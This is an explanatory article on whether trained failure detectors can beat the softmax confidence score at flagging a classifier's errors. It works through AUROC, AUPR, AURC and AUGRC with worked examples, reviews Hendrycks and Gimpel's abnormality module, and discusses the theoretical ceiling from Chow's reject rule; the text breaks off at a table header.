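# Can learned detectors beat the softmax baseline at finding a classifier's errors?

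## What does a failure detector do, and how is it scored?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", a tissue scan "tumour" or "no tumour", or a news story by subject. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and even good ones make mistakes. A wrong answer comes out in the same form as a right one, so users cannot tell the difference without checking.

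A failure detector gives each of a classifier's predictions a confidence score, which is meant to be lower for errors. When the score is low, a person or a fallback system takes over. For example, a hospital might send low-scoring scans to a radiologist. The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

A neural classifier usually computes a probability for the class it picks, and this probability can serve as a confidence score without extra training. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made it the standard that later methods have to beat. Researchers have since built many trained detectors, which are models or added network parts fitted to produce a better score. Whether the extra training helps depends a good deal on what counts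 as a failure and how the detector is scored.

### From logits to a decision

For each input, the last layer of a classifier with *K* classes produces *K* raw numbers, one per class. These are the logits, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the softmax score, also called the maximum softmax probability or the softmax response. With *K* classes, the score is at least 1/*K*, which is 0.5 when there are two classes.

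*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the subject with an imaginary classifier that sorts pictures into apes and bears. If such a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 3 for "ape" and 1 for "bear", the exponentials are 20.1 and 2.7, so the probability of "ape" is 20.1/22.8, or 0.88. If the ape logit were 4 instead of 3, the probability would be 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many of the confident wrong answers that classifiers give to this fast growth of the exponential. Adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between logits.

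A threshold turns any confidence score into a decision, whether the score comes from the softmax function or a separate model. The system accepts the prediction for input *x* if the score *g*(*x*) is at least the threshold τ, and flags it otherwise. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the pair of classifier and score a selective classifier, and the field is usually called selective classification.

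Suppose the classifier labels ten photographs with scores of .99, .97, .95, .93, .90, .85, .80, .70, .65 and .60, and the predictions at .90 and .60 are wrong. With a threshold of .80, the system accepts seven predictions, one of them wrong, and flags three, two of them correct. To catch the error at .90 as well, the system needs a threshold above .90, but then it also flags the four correct predictions at .85, .80, .70 and .65.

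### Three reasons to flag a prediction

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish three sources of failure, and different research communities have grown up around them.

In the simplest case, the classifier misclassifies a photograph from the same source as the training pictures. This may happen because the animal is half hidden or because the network fits that kind of picture badly. Misclassification detection is the task of telling these errors from correct predictions.

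Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct labels don't. A picture may be blurred, come from another hospital's scanner, or show a breed of ape that was missing from the training set. The correct label for the new breed is still "ape", and the classifier may well predict it. A detector should therefore flag only the classifier's errors, because flagging every blurred picture would reject correct predictions along with wrong ones.

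A novel input belongs to a class that the classifier never learned. If a classifier that knows only "ape" and "bear" is given a picture of a meerkat or a house number, neither answer can be right, but the softmax function still divides a total probability of 1 between the two. Researchers often separate near cases, such as the meerkat, which is also an animal in a landscape, from far ones, such as the house number, which is unrelated to the task.

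Testing a detector on these cases requires different labels. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, which deals with unfamiliar inputs, commonly label each test input as familiar or unfamiliar and check whether the score separates the two groups. Jaeger and colleagues object that this rewards a method for accepting a familiar picture even when the classifier has misclassified it. They instead label each input by whether the prediction was right, and count every novel input as a failure by definition. Failure detection in this wide sense covers all three cases, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise scores detectors on test sets that mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The ten photographs above are all familiar, so detecting their errors involves only misclassification detection.

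### Scoring the separation: AUROC and AUPR

A threshold that suits a cancer clinic may be wrong for a photo album, so to compare scores in general, researchers mostly use measures that cover all thresholds.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct predictions that the system accepts against the share of wrong ones it accepts, at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half, so it can be computed by hand by comparing pairs. The ten photographs contain eight correct and two wrong predictions, which makes 16 pairs. Four correct predictions score higher than the wrong prediction scored .90, and all eight score higher than the one scored .60. AUROC is therefore 12/16, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5,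 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. If each of the eight correct predictions occurred ten times, there would be 80 correct predictions and still two wrong ones. The error rate would drop from 20% to 2.4%, but AUROC would stay at 0.75. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing results across data sets, but less helpful to the person who has to work through the flags. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that readers misjudge ROC curves when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose there are 100 errors among 10,000 predictions. A detector that catches 90 of the errors and flags only 5% of the correct predictions sounds excellent, but 495 of its 585 flags are false alarms.

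AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, shows the effect of false alarms. When the task is to find errors, precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that are flagged. AUPR averages precision over the levels of recall. In the example, the system flags predictions from the lowest score up. The lowest score, 0.60, belongs to an error, so precision starts at 1. The other error is sixth from the bottom, where precision is 2/6, so AUPR is the average of the two, 0.67. In the version with 80 correct predictions, the second error comes 42nd, where precision is 2/42, and AUPR falls to 0.52, although the score separates right from wrong as well as before.

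The reason is that a detector that guesses gets an AUPR of roughly the error rate, which is 0.20 in one case and 0.024 in the other. An AUPR therefore means little unless it is reported with this chance level and with the group being detected. If the correct predictions are the target, the same ten photographs give an AUPR of 0.93, against a chance level of 0.80. The effect is large in real results. For the softmax score, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUPR for errors of 62% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 48% on MNIST (handwritten digits), but an AUROC of 87% on CIFAR-100 and 97% on MNIST. AUPR was higher on CIFAR-100 because the classifier made twelve times as many errors there. Jaeger and colleagues add that AUPR for errors is typically highest at the start of a classifier's training, when the classifier is at its worst.

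Many researchers hold that AUPR is the better measure when errors are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes this, showing that AUPR has no general advantage under imbalance and can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where the target is more frequent. The dispute matters less when a trained detector and the softmax score are compared on the same predictions of the same classifier, because the error rate is then identical for both. But if training the detector also changes the classifier, the two methods are scored on different sets of errors, and neither AUROC nor AUPR corrects for that.

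### Coverage, selective error and AURC

Someone who deploys a classifier with a detector usually also wants to know how many predictions the system will accept and how many of those will be wrong. Coverage is the share of inputs whose predictions the system accepts, and selective error is the error rate among those predictions. In the table, the threshold falls past one photograph at a time.

| Predictions accepted | Lowest score accepted | Is that prediction right? | Selective error | Selective error with perfect ordering |
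|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .99 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | .97 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | .95 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | .93 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | .90 | no | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | .85 | yes | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | .80 | yes | 0.143 | 0 |
| 8 | .70 | yes | 0.125 | 0 |
| 9 | .65 | yes | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 10 | .60 | no | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| **Average** | | | **0.095** | **0.031** |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) shows one for the softmax score on 10,000 CIFAR-100 pictures. The selective error was about 29% when every prediction was accepted and about 6% when only the more confident half were accepted.

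They propose to summarise the curve by the area under it, AURC, which is the average of the selective error over all coverage levels:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ highest-scoring predictions}}{k}$$

For the ten photographs, AURC is about 0.095. Lower is better, but a classifier that makes any errors can't reach zero, because at full coverage the system accepts all of them. If both errors had the lowest scores, AURC would be about 0.031, but that assumes an ordering made in hindsight, and it is harder to say how close a real detector could come. The value also depends slightly on how the area is calculated. Jaeger and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives about 0.085 for the ten photographs. Over thousands of predictions, the two methods give nearly the same result.

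AURC depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of molecule identification, points out that a classifier with many errors has a high AURC even if its score separates them perfectly. It rescales AURC so that perfect ordering gives 0 and random ordering gives 1. Under random ordering, the selective error equals the overall error rate at every coverage. That rate is 0.20 in the example, so the ten photographs get (0.095 − 0.031)/(0.200 − 0.031), or about 0.38. Geifman and colleagues had only subtracted the perfect value, which gives an "excess AURC" of 0.064. Jaeger and colleagues see an advantage in combining accuracy and ranking, because a method that helps the classifier avoid errors and a method that catches them afterwards both reduce the number of wrong answers that get through, and AURC puts both methods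 on one scale.

In the example, the error at .90 contributes 0.085 of the total of 0.095, and the error at .60 only 0.010. Once the system accepts a wrong prediction, that error counts in every later average, and it raises the average most when few predictions have been accepted. If the highest-scoring of the ten predictions had been wrong, that error alone would have added 0.29. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that, in a large sample, an error gets the weight −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of predictions that score no higher than it does. The weight grows without limit as *G* approaches 1.

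AURC's weighting lets a few confident errors outweigh all the others, so a system with better accuracy and better ranking can get a worse AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. AUGRC replaces the selective error with the share of all predictions, including flagged ones, that are both wrong and accepted, so an error's weight rises only in proportion to its rank.

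When errors are simply right or wrong, AUGRC follows directly from AUROC and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\cdot \mathrm{acc}\cdot(1-\mathrm{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$$

With an AUROC of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.8, the score for the ten photographs is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. A perfect ordering would give 0.02.

The correction changes results in practice. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, Traub and colleagues found a system that beat another on both accuracy and AUROC but lost on AURC. A handful of its 446 errors accounted for most of the loss on AURC, and the images involved were ambiguous or mislabeled. When they ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six data sets. A narrow win on AURC is therefore weak evidence that one detector ranks predictions better than another. Paul Jaeger co-wrote both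 this paper and the 2022 study that recommended AURC as the primary measure, so the criticism comes from within the same group.

None of these measures accounts for how serious an error is, so a missed tumour counts the same as a mislabelled holiday photo. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have equal AURC while one makes worse mistakes among its confident answers, and that the same holds for any measure that depends only on the order of right and wrong predictions.

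### Ranking and calibration

A softmax score of 0.80 can be read as an 80% chance of being right only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.80 are correct. The usual test sorts predictions into bins by score, then averages the gap between mean score and accuracy across the bins. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses 15 bins. Scores can rank predictions well without being calibrated, because ranking depends only on whether wrong predictions tend to get lower scores than right ones.

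A score can be well calibrated without ranking predictions well, and vice versa. If all ten photographs get a score of .80, calibration on this set is perfect, because eight of the ten predictions are right. But no threshold can separate the errors from the correct predictions, so the score is useless for detecting errors, AUROC drops to 0.5 and AURC rises to 0.20. If each of the original scores is squared instead, .99 becomes .98 and .60 becomes .36. The average score falls to 0.71 against an accuracy of 80%, which is poor calibration, but AUROC, AURC and AUGRC stay the same because the order has not changed.

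A failure detector needs a score that ranks right predictions above wrong ones, even if the score is misleading as a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel argued for the softmax score on this basis. They thought it misleading as a probability, since wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 averaged 80%, but useful as a detector because right predictions tended to score even higher. Recalibrating a score will therefore seldom improve it as a detector. Most calibration methods stretch or squeeze the scale, and Rabanser and Papernot find that this rarely changes the order of the predictions.

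Choosing a threshold doesn't require calibrated scores either. One can use labelled examples held out from training to find the cut-off that flags, say, 20% of cases, or that leaves at most 5% errors among the accepted ones. Jaeger and colleagues tried a version of this with a statistical guarantee, using a trained detector on CIFAR-100 and a permitted error rate of 15%. The thresholds kept the error rate within a negligible margin of the target on new images of the same kind, but the guarantee began to fail on corrupted images.

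## What did the first attempt to beat the softmax score show?

Hendrycks (2022) recalls in *Machine Learning Safety* that few researchers were working on anomaly detection with deep networks in 2016, and that models estimating an input's probability did little better than guessing. He and Kevin Gimpel hoped to revive the field with a standard set of tests and a simple baseline. They built the tests largely from existing classification data sets, often training a classifier on one and taking unfamiliar inputs from another.

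Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the softmax score on both misclassified examples and unfamiliar inputs. They also trained a detector, the abnormality module, which beat the softmax score by a wide margin on unfamiliar inputs, but they reported no results for it on misclassified examples.

### The softmax score as an error detector

The error detection tests used ordinary image and text classifiers. The chance level of AUPR for errors equals the error rate, so one column in the table gives both.

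| Task | Error rate (and chance AUPR) | AUPR for errors | AUROC | Average score of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 1.7% | 48% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | 5% | 43% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 21% | 62% | 87% | 66% |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | 12% | 36% | 82% | 74% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 42% | 89% | 53% |
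| Reuters news, 6 subjects | 2.5% | 35% | 89% | 77% |
| Reuters news, 40 subjects | 7.6% | 45% | 91% | 62% |
| Parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* | 3.7% | 51% | 96% | 71% |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 13% | 53% | 89% | 69% |

The softmax score beat guessing on all nine tasks, and AUPR for errors was between about three and 28 times its chance level. The classifiers ranged from a deep residual network for the CIFAR photographs to a linear model over averaged word vectors for the film reviews, so the result was not limited to one type of network. The table omits speech recognition because a transcript can be wrong to any degree, so transcripts can't be cleanly divided into right and wrong.

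The scores still left room for improvement. The CIFAR-10 classifier got 496 of 10,000 test pictures wrong. With an AUROC of 93%, an error scores higher than 7% of the correct predictions on average, or about 670 pictures. Someone checking the pictures from the lowest score up therefore has to go through many correct predictions to reach the more confident errors, which keeps AUPR down to 43%.

### How errors can average 80% and still rank low

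Errors can average 80% and still rank low if most correct predictions score close to 100%.

*MNIST Softmax Stats*, a notebook with the code and output of the digit experiment, reports an average softmax score of 99.755% for correct predictions and 84.8% for wrong ones. Since no score can exceed 100%, at most 1.6% of the correct predictions can have scored 84.8% or lower without pulling their average below 99.755%. An error that scores 84.8% therefore ranks below at least 98% of the correct predictions. AUROC in this run was 97.8%.

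The errors' scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 18 points against 3 for the correct predictions. Some errors therefore scored well above the average for errors, and a threshold high enough to catch them will also flag more correct predictions. The lower AUROC on CIFAR-10 indicates that the two groups' scores overlap more there.

### How the abnormality module works

The abnormality module uses information inside the network that the softmax score leaves out. The companion notebook, *MNIST Abnormality Module*, contains the code for handwritten digits.

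The code starts with a classifier that has three hidden layers of 256 units each. A decoder branches off after the second hidden layer. It squeezes that layer's output into 128 numbers and then tries to rebuild the original picture of 784 pixels from them. The classifier and the decoder train together on ordinary digits, for 30 passes through the data, with a joint loss:

$$L = 0.9\,L_{\text{class}} + 0.1\cdot\frac{1}{784}\sum_{i=1}^{784}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

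*L*class is the usual classification loss, *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, and *x̂*ᵢ is the decoder's version of that pixel. The decoder learns only from digits, so it should rebuild digits well and other pictures badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests an unfamiliar input.

Training then stops for both parts. The classifier's predictions no longer change, so the module and the softmax score can be compared on the same predictions.

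Next, the code adds new layers that take in the ten logits, each pixel's squared reconstruction error, and the second hidden layer's output, and compute one number between 0 and 1, where 1 means normal. These layers train on batches in which a third of the pictures are clean digits, labelled 1, and two thirds are distorted digits, labelled 0. About half of the distorted digits have random noise, a quarter are blurred, and most of the rest lie on their side. The code adds noise to zeros instead of turning them, presumably because a zero looks much the same on its side. After 15 passes, the new layers mislabelled only about 0.2% of the training pictures.

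These labels don't depend on whether the classifier got the digit right. A clean digit that the classifier misclassifies still gets the label 1, so the module learns to tell clean pictures from distorted ones and isn't trained directly to give errors a low score.

### Results on digits and speech

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how well the softmax score and the module separated correctly classified MNIST digits from five kinds of unfamiliar picture, one kind at a time. The average AUROC was 93% with the softmax score and 100%, after rounding, with the module. The largest gains were on typeface letters, from 87% to almost 100%, and pure random noise, from 88% to 100%. There was little room for improvement on black-and-white photographs, where the softmax score already reached 98%. The module had trained on noisy digits but never on letters or photographs, so it generalised to new kinds of input.

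The speech experiment used TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences, and a classifier that identifies the speech sound at one moment in a recording. The module trained on clean recordings and on recordings with artificial white, pink or brown noise. The tests used everyday noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains, as well as Chinese speech. Average AUROC rose from 80% with the softmax score to 97% with the module. In restaurant noise, where the softmax score did worst, AUROC rose from 68% to 95%. The module did least well on Chinese speech, where AUROC rose from 79% to 90%.

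A later method also beat the baseline on unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the method cut the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

### What the module detected

The module's tests compared abnormal inputs only with familiar inputs that the classifier had got right. On TIMIT, this excluded the nearly 30% of clean speech samples that the classifier had got wrong. Every distorted sample counted as abnormal, including the roughly 70% that the classifier still got right.

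The distortions hardly changed the classifier's error rate, which was 29.69% on the clean test set and averaged 30.43% on distorted samples. Suppose a perfect distortion detector receives 1,000 clean and 1,000 distorted samples. It flags all the distorted ones, which include about 304 errors and 696 correct predictions, and accepts all the clean ones, which include about 297 errors. The error rate among accepted predictions is then 29.7%, compared with 30.1% without a detector. A detector with an AUROC of 100% for distortion would therefore have an AUROC of only 50.4% for errors, barely better than guessing. The module's 97% on TIMIT measures how well it detected distortion, and detecting distortion was nearly useless for finding the classifier's errors.

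Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the weak softmax results on TIMIT to the small loss of accuracy. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they added the same kinds of noise to recordings for a different speech recogniser, its errors more than doubled, and the softmax score detected the noise with an AUROC of 98% to 100%. The comparison is loose because the two recognisers differ in design, but it is consistent with the score falling mainly when noise makes the classifier less accurate. Even so, the AUROC of 80% on TIMIT is well above chance, so the score also fell on many distorted samples that the recogniser still classified correctly.

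The authors considered it a strength that the module could detect a change that did little harm to accuracy. They argued that, in practice, it may be important to know that an input is unfamiliar even if it does not greatly confuse the network. That is a reasonable aim for a tool that monitors changes in the data, but not for a failure detector.

The digit results are better evidence for failure detection in the wide sense, which counts novel inputs as failures. The module caught more of the letters and photographs given to the digit classifier than the softmax score did. It is unclear whether the module also caught misread digits, because the notebook reports an AUROC for separating right from wrong digits only for the softmax score (96.7%).

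The notebook's other results do allow a partial check. For handwritten characters from other alphabets, *MNIST Abnormality Module* gives one AUROC that compares them with all 10,000 test digits and another that compares them with the correctly classified digits only. The difference comes from the 146 misclassified digits. For the module, the two values are 99.50% and 99.59%, so the AUROC *a* for misclassified digits against foreign characters follows from

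$$99.50 = 0.9854 \times 99.59 + 0.0146 \times a$$

which gives about 93%. The same calculation for the softmax score, with 94.12% and 94.81%, gives about 48%. The softmax score thus placed misread digits at about the same level as foreign characters, and a failure detector should indeed give both a low score. The module rated most misread digits as more normal than the characters. A threshold that flags most of the characters would therefore let most of the misread digits through. These values don't reveal how the module ranked misread digits against correctly read ones, so they can't settle whether it was better or worse than the softmax score at finding errors.

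### An uneven contest

The module also had the advantage of training on examples labeled "abnormal", whereas the softmax score came from a classifier trained only on ordinary data. It used the reconstruction error and several extra layers as well. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test these differences separately, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from each.

A softmax classifier can benefit from abnormal examples too. Hendrycks describes a later method, Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes on anomalous examples. He reports that this also lowers its confidence on new kinds of anomaly. A fairer comparison would have given the softmax classifier the same noisy examples as the learned detector.

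The choice of classifier also affects the results. In the first version of the paper, from October 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that their CIFAR-10 classifier gave pure random noise an average softmax score of 98%, and that the score separated noise from photographs with an AUROC of 84%. For the final version they trained a wider network for longer. The average score on noise fell to 77%, and the AUROC rose to 97%. This 13-point gain, made without a learned detector, is not far from the module's 17-point gain on TIMIT. The AUROC for detecting errors stayed at 93%. Because a change of network can greatly alter results on unfamiliar inputs without altering error detection, it is hard to generalise from tests of the module on a single classifier per data set.

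Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the baseline "can be beaten in some cases". Their results support this for unfamiliar inputs, where the module beat the baseline on all 14 test sets. But they had also proposed the softmax score as a baseline for finding errors, and they offered no evidence that the module could beat it on that task. In their introduction they claim less than their tables show, writing that the module outperforms the baseline on "some (but not all) tasks" without naming any on which it fell short. A direct test of error detection needs a detector that learns from the classifier's own right and wrong predictions, and other researchers later built such detectors.

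## How well could any detector do?

Suppose the ape-and-bear classifier receives a batch of photographs too blurred to tell the animals apart, and 65% show an ape and 35% a bear. Its best answer is "ape" every time, which will be wrong for 35% of them. A detector given the same photographs can learn that these predictions are risky, but not which ones are wrong. Every detector's performance therefore has a limit, usually below perfect separation of correct and incorrect predictions, and training can improve on the softmax score only by the gap between the softmax score's performance and that limit.

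### The best possible ranking

The ceiling depends on the correctness probability, which is the true chance, given the input, that the classifier's prediction is right:

$$\eta_h(x) = \Pr(h(x) = Y \mid X = x)$$

Here *h* is the classifier, *x* the input and *Y* the correct label. For the blurred photographs, *η*ₕ(*x*) is 0.65.

The expected accuracy among accepted predictions is the average of *η*ₕ(*x*) over the accepted inputs. Suppose a system accepts a group of photographs that the classifier has a 0.7 chance of getting right, and flags an equally large group that it has a 0.8 chance of getting right. Swapping the two groups raises accuracy and leaves coverage unchanged. When no such swap is left, every accepted input is at least as likely to be classified correctly as every flagged one. Ranking inputs by *η*ₕ(*x*) therefore gives the lowest selective error at every coverage, and the lowest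 AURC.

Ranking by *η*ₕ also gives the highest AUROC. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to separate two groups is to rank each case by how many times more common it is in one group than in the other. For right and wrong predictions, that ratio is proportional to *η*ₕ/(1 − *η*ₕ), which rises with *η*ₕ.

The argument holds for any detector that computes its score from the input. Logits, hidden layers and reconstruction errors all come from the same image, so a detector that uses them has the same performance limit. Only information from outside the image, such as a second photograph or a patient's history, could raise that limit.

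### From Chow's rule to any classifier

The idea is almost as old as automatic character recognition. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading worn or badly printed characters as a decision theory problem. Chow assumed that the statistics of the characters and the noise were known, and assigned a loss to each kind of error, to rejection and to correct recognition. The best system has the lowest expected loss.

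In the simplest case an error costs 1, a rejection costs *d* and a correct answer costs nothing. Accepting a prediction then costs 1 − *η*ₕ(*x*) on average, and rejecting it costs *d*, so the system should accept when

$$\eta_h(x) \ge 1 - d$$

If having a radiologist check a scan costs a tenth as much as a wrong answer, the system should accept only predictions with at least a 0.9 chance of being right. Highleyman (1962) credits Chow with the general solution and discusses fixed costs of this kind, but later researchers usually cite Chow's 1970 paper, which analyses the trade-off between error rate and rejection rate.

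Chow designed the classifier and the reject rule together, so that the system always picks the best class for each character. Someone who adds a detector today usually has a finished classifier that may pick the wrong class even where the input makes the right one clear. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the same kind of rule is optimal for any fixed classifier. They consider three goals:

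- the lowest total cost, when each rejection has a price
- the highest coverage, when the selective error must stay below a limit
- the lowest selective error, when coverage must reach a minimum

For all three goals, the best system accepts inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold and flags those above it. When every error counts the same, the expected loss is 1 − *η*ₕ(*x*). The goals differ only in the threshold and in how the system treats inputs exactly at it, some of which it may have to accept at random. Franc and colleagues knew of no earlier formal definition of the third goal, although the abstract of Chow's 1957 paper lists minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate as an alternative aim.

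A detector doesn't have to estimate *η*ₕ(*x*) itself, because only the order matters. Franc and colleagues call a score proper if it always ranks an input with a lower expected loss as less uncertain than one with a higher expected loss.

They also show that training can reach the ceiling in principle. If a detector learns to predict the classifier's loss (0 for a right prediction, 1 for a wrong one) by minimising squared error, its best possible output for each input is exactly 1 − *η*ₕ(*x*). The proof assumes the detector can represent any function and the expected error over the whole population is known. With a limited network and finite examples, a trained detector may do worse than the softmax score.

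### When the softmax score is already the best

Suppose the softmax output equals the true class posterior, the probability of each class given the input. The softmax score, which is the largest of these probabilities, is then the chance that the prediction is right, *η*ₕ(*x*), and no detector can beat it. This score is also unbeatable when the softmax output is inexact, as long as it ranks inputs in the same order as *η*ₕ(*x*).

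A trained detector can therefore win only where the softmax score puts inputs in the wrong order or leaves out information about them.

The order can be wrong if a network is more overconfident about bears than about apes. The label "bear" with a score of 0.90 might be right 80% of the time, and the label "ape" with a score of 0.85 might be right 90% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the example, a lower threshold for "ape" than for "bear" would correct the order, and the detector would need only the score and the predicted class.

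The score lacks useful information when two inputs get the same score but the classifier is more likely to be right on one than the other. A sharp photograph and a blurred one might both get 0.80, although the classifier is right on 95% of such sharp pictures and only 65% of such blurred ones. No function of the score alone can separate them. A detector would have to use the other logits, a hidden layer or the picture itself. Any of these may allow a better ranking, but none can do better than the best ranking possible from the whole input.

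### How far is the ceiling from perfection?

Researchers often compare a detector with the perfect ordering from the first section, in which every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot call this standard the perfect-ordering oracle. For a classifier with accuracy *a*, the oracle's accuracy at coverage *c* is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{oracle}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

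The oracle can accept only correct predictions until none are left. This requires knowing the correct labels, which the input may not determine. Rabanser and Papernot describe the oracle as ranking inputs by their correctness probability, but that ranking matches the formula above only if every probability is 0 or 1. They claim in their proof that a classifier with accuracy *a* must have a correctness probability of 1 on at least a share *a* of its inputs. On the blurred photographs, accuracy is 65%, but no input has a correctness probability of 1.

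They define the selective classification gap, Δ(*c*), as the oracle's accuracy minus the accuracy of the real system at the same coverage. Averaged over all coverage levels, it equals the excess AURC. An intermediate step in their proof splits the gap exactly in two. If best(*c*) is the accuracy that ranking by *η*ₕ(*x*) would give, then

$$\Delta(c) = \underbrace{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{oracle}}(c) - \mathrm{best}(c)}_{\text{unreachable}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{best}(c) - \mathrm{acc}(c)}_{\text{ranking regret}}$$

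No detector can eliminate the unreachable part, because it comes from uncertainty that the input doesn't resolve. A better detector can recover only the ranking regret, which is the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong inputs.

For example, suppose half the inputs are sharp photographs, which the classifier gets right with probability 0.95, and half are blurred ones, which it gets right with probability 0.65. Its accuracy is then 80%. Suppose also that its softmax score is 0.86 for half of the inputs and 0.74 for the rest, and that the higher-scoring half is 70% sharp and 30% blurred, while the lower-scoring half is 30% sharp and 70% blurred. The score is then perfectly calibrated, because the classifier's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86 on the higher-scoring half and 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.74 on the lower-scoring half.

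| Coverage | Oracle | Best possible detector | Softmax score | Unreachable | Ranking regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

At 50% coverage, the best possible detector accepts all the sharp photographs and no blurred ones, so it can't exceed 0.95. At 75%, it has to accept half of the blurred ones as well. The softmax score is 18 points below the oracle at that coverage, but the best possible detector would recover only three of those points.

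AUROC also has a ceiling, of 0.73. The sharp photographs contain 59.4% of the correct predictions and 12.5% of the errors, and with only two groups to rank, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares. The softmax score reaches 0.59, so a detector can improve on it by at most 0.14. Comparing it with a perfect 1.00 would overstate the room for improvement as 0.41. Excess AURC overstates the room too, since it is 0.137 for the softmax score and would still be 0.075 for the best possible detector.

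On real data, the correctness probabilities are unknown, so this split is hard to measure. An AUROC of 0.85 might be close to the best achievable score on one data set and far below it on another.

### When a better detector is a better classifier

In a two-class task, a prediction with less than a 0.5 chance of being right should be switched to the other class. If a detector finds a group of photographs labelled "ape" that are right only 30% of the time, relabelling them "bear" makes them right 70% of the time. This improves the classifier, so it is more useful than flagging the photographs as likely errors. With three or more classes, the best prediction can still have less than a 0.5 chance of being right. If the class probabilities for an input are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the most likely class is wrong 60% of the time, but switching to either of the others would raise that to 70%.

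Correcting such predictions can make error detection look worse. Suppose 90% of the inputs in a two-class task have a 0.95 chance of being classified correctly and 10% have a 0.30 chance. Accuracy is 88.5%, and the best possible AUROC is 0.79. Switching the second group's predictions to the other class raises its chance to 0.70 and accuracy to 92.5%, but the best possible AUROC falls to 0.66 because the switch removed errors that were easy to find. Selective accuracy doesn't fall at any coverage, so the user is better off despite the lower AUROC. Franc and colleagues prove that a user who can choose both the classifier and the detector loses nothing by starting from the Bayes classifier, which always picks the most probable class when all errors are equally bad.

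Clear labels raise the ceiling, but they don't make it easy to reach. If every photograph clearly shows either an ape or a bear, the correctness probability is always 0 or 1, so the unreachable part of the gap is zero and the whole gap is ranking regret. A detector that closed the gap would catch every error, and switching the labels it flagged would produce a perfect classifier. Someone who could train such a detector could have trained a better classifier. The theoretical ceiling is therefore a generous estimate of the room for improvement on data sets with clear labels, because a detector usually learns from much the same kind of data as the classifier, which still makes errors after training on it.

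### A five-part account of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot propose an error budget for the selective classification gap with five terms instead of two. For a two-class task with labels 0 and 1, they bound the gap by the sum of these terms, writing *η*(*x*) for the chance that the correct label is 1.

| Term | Definition | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
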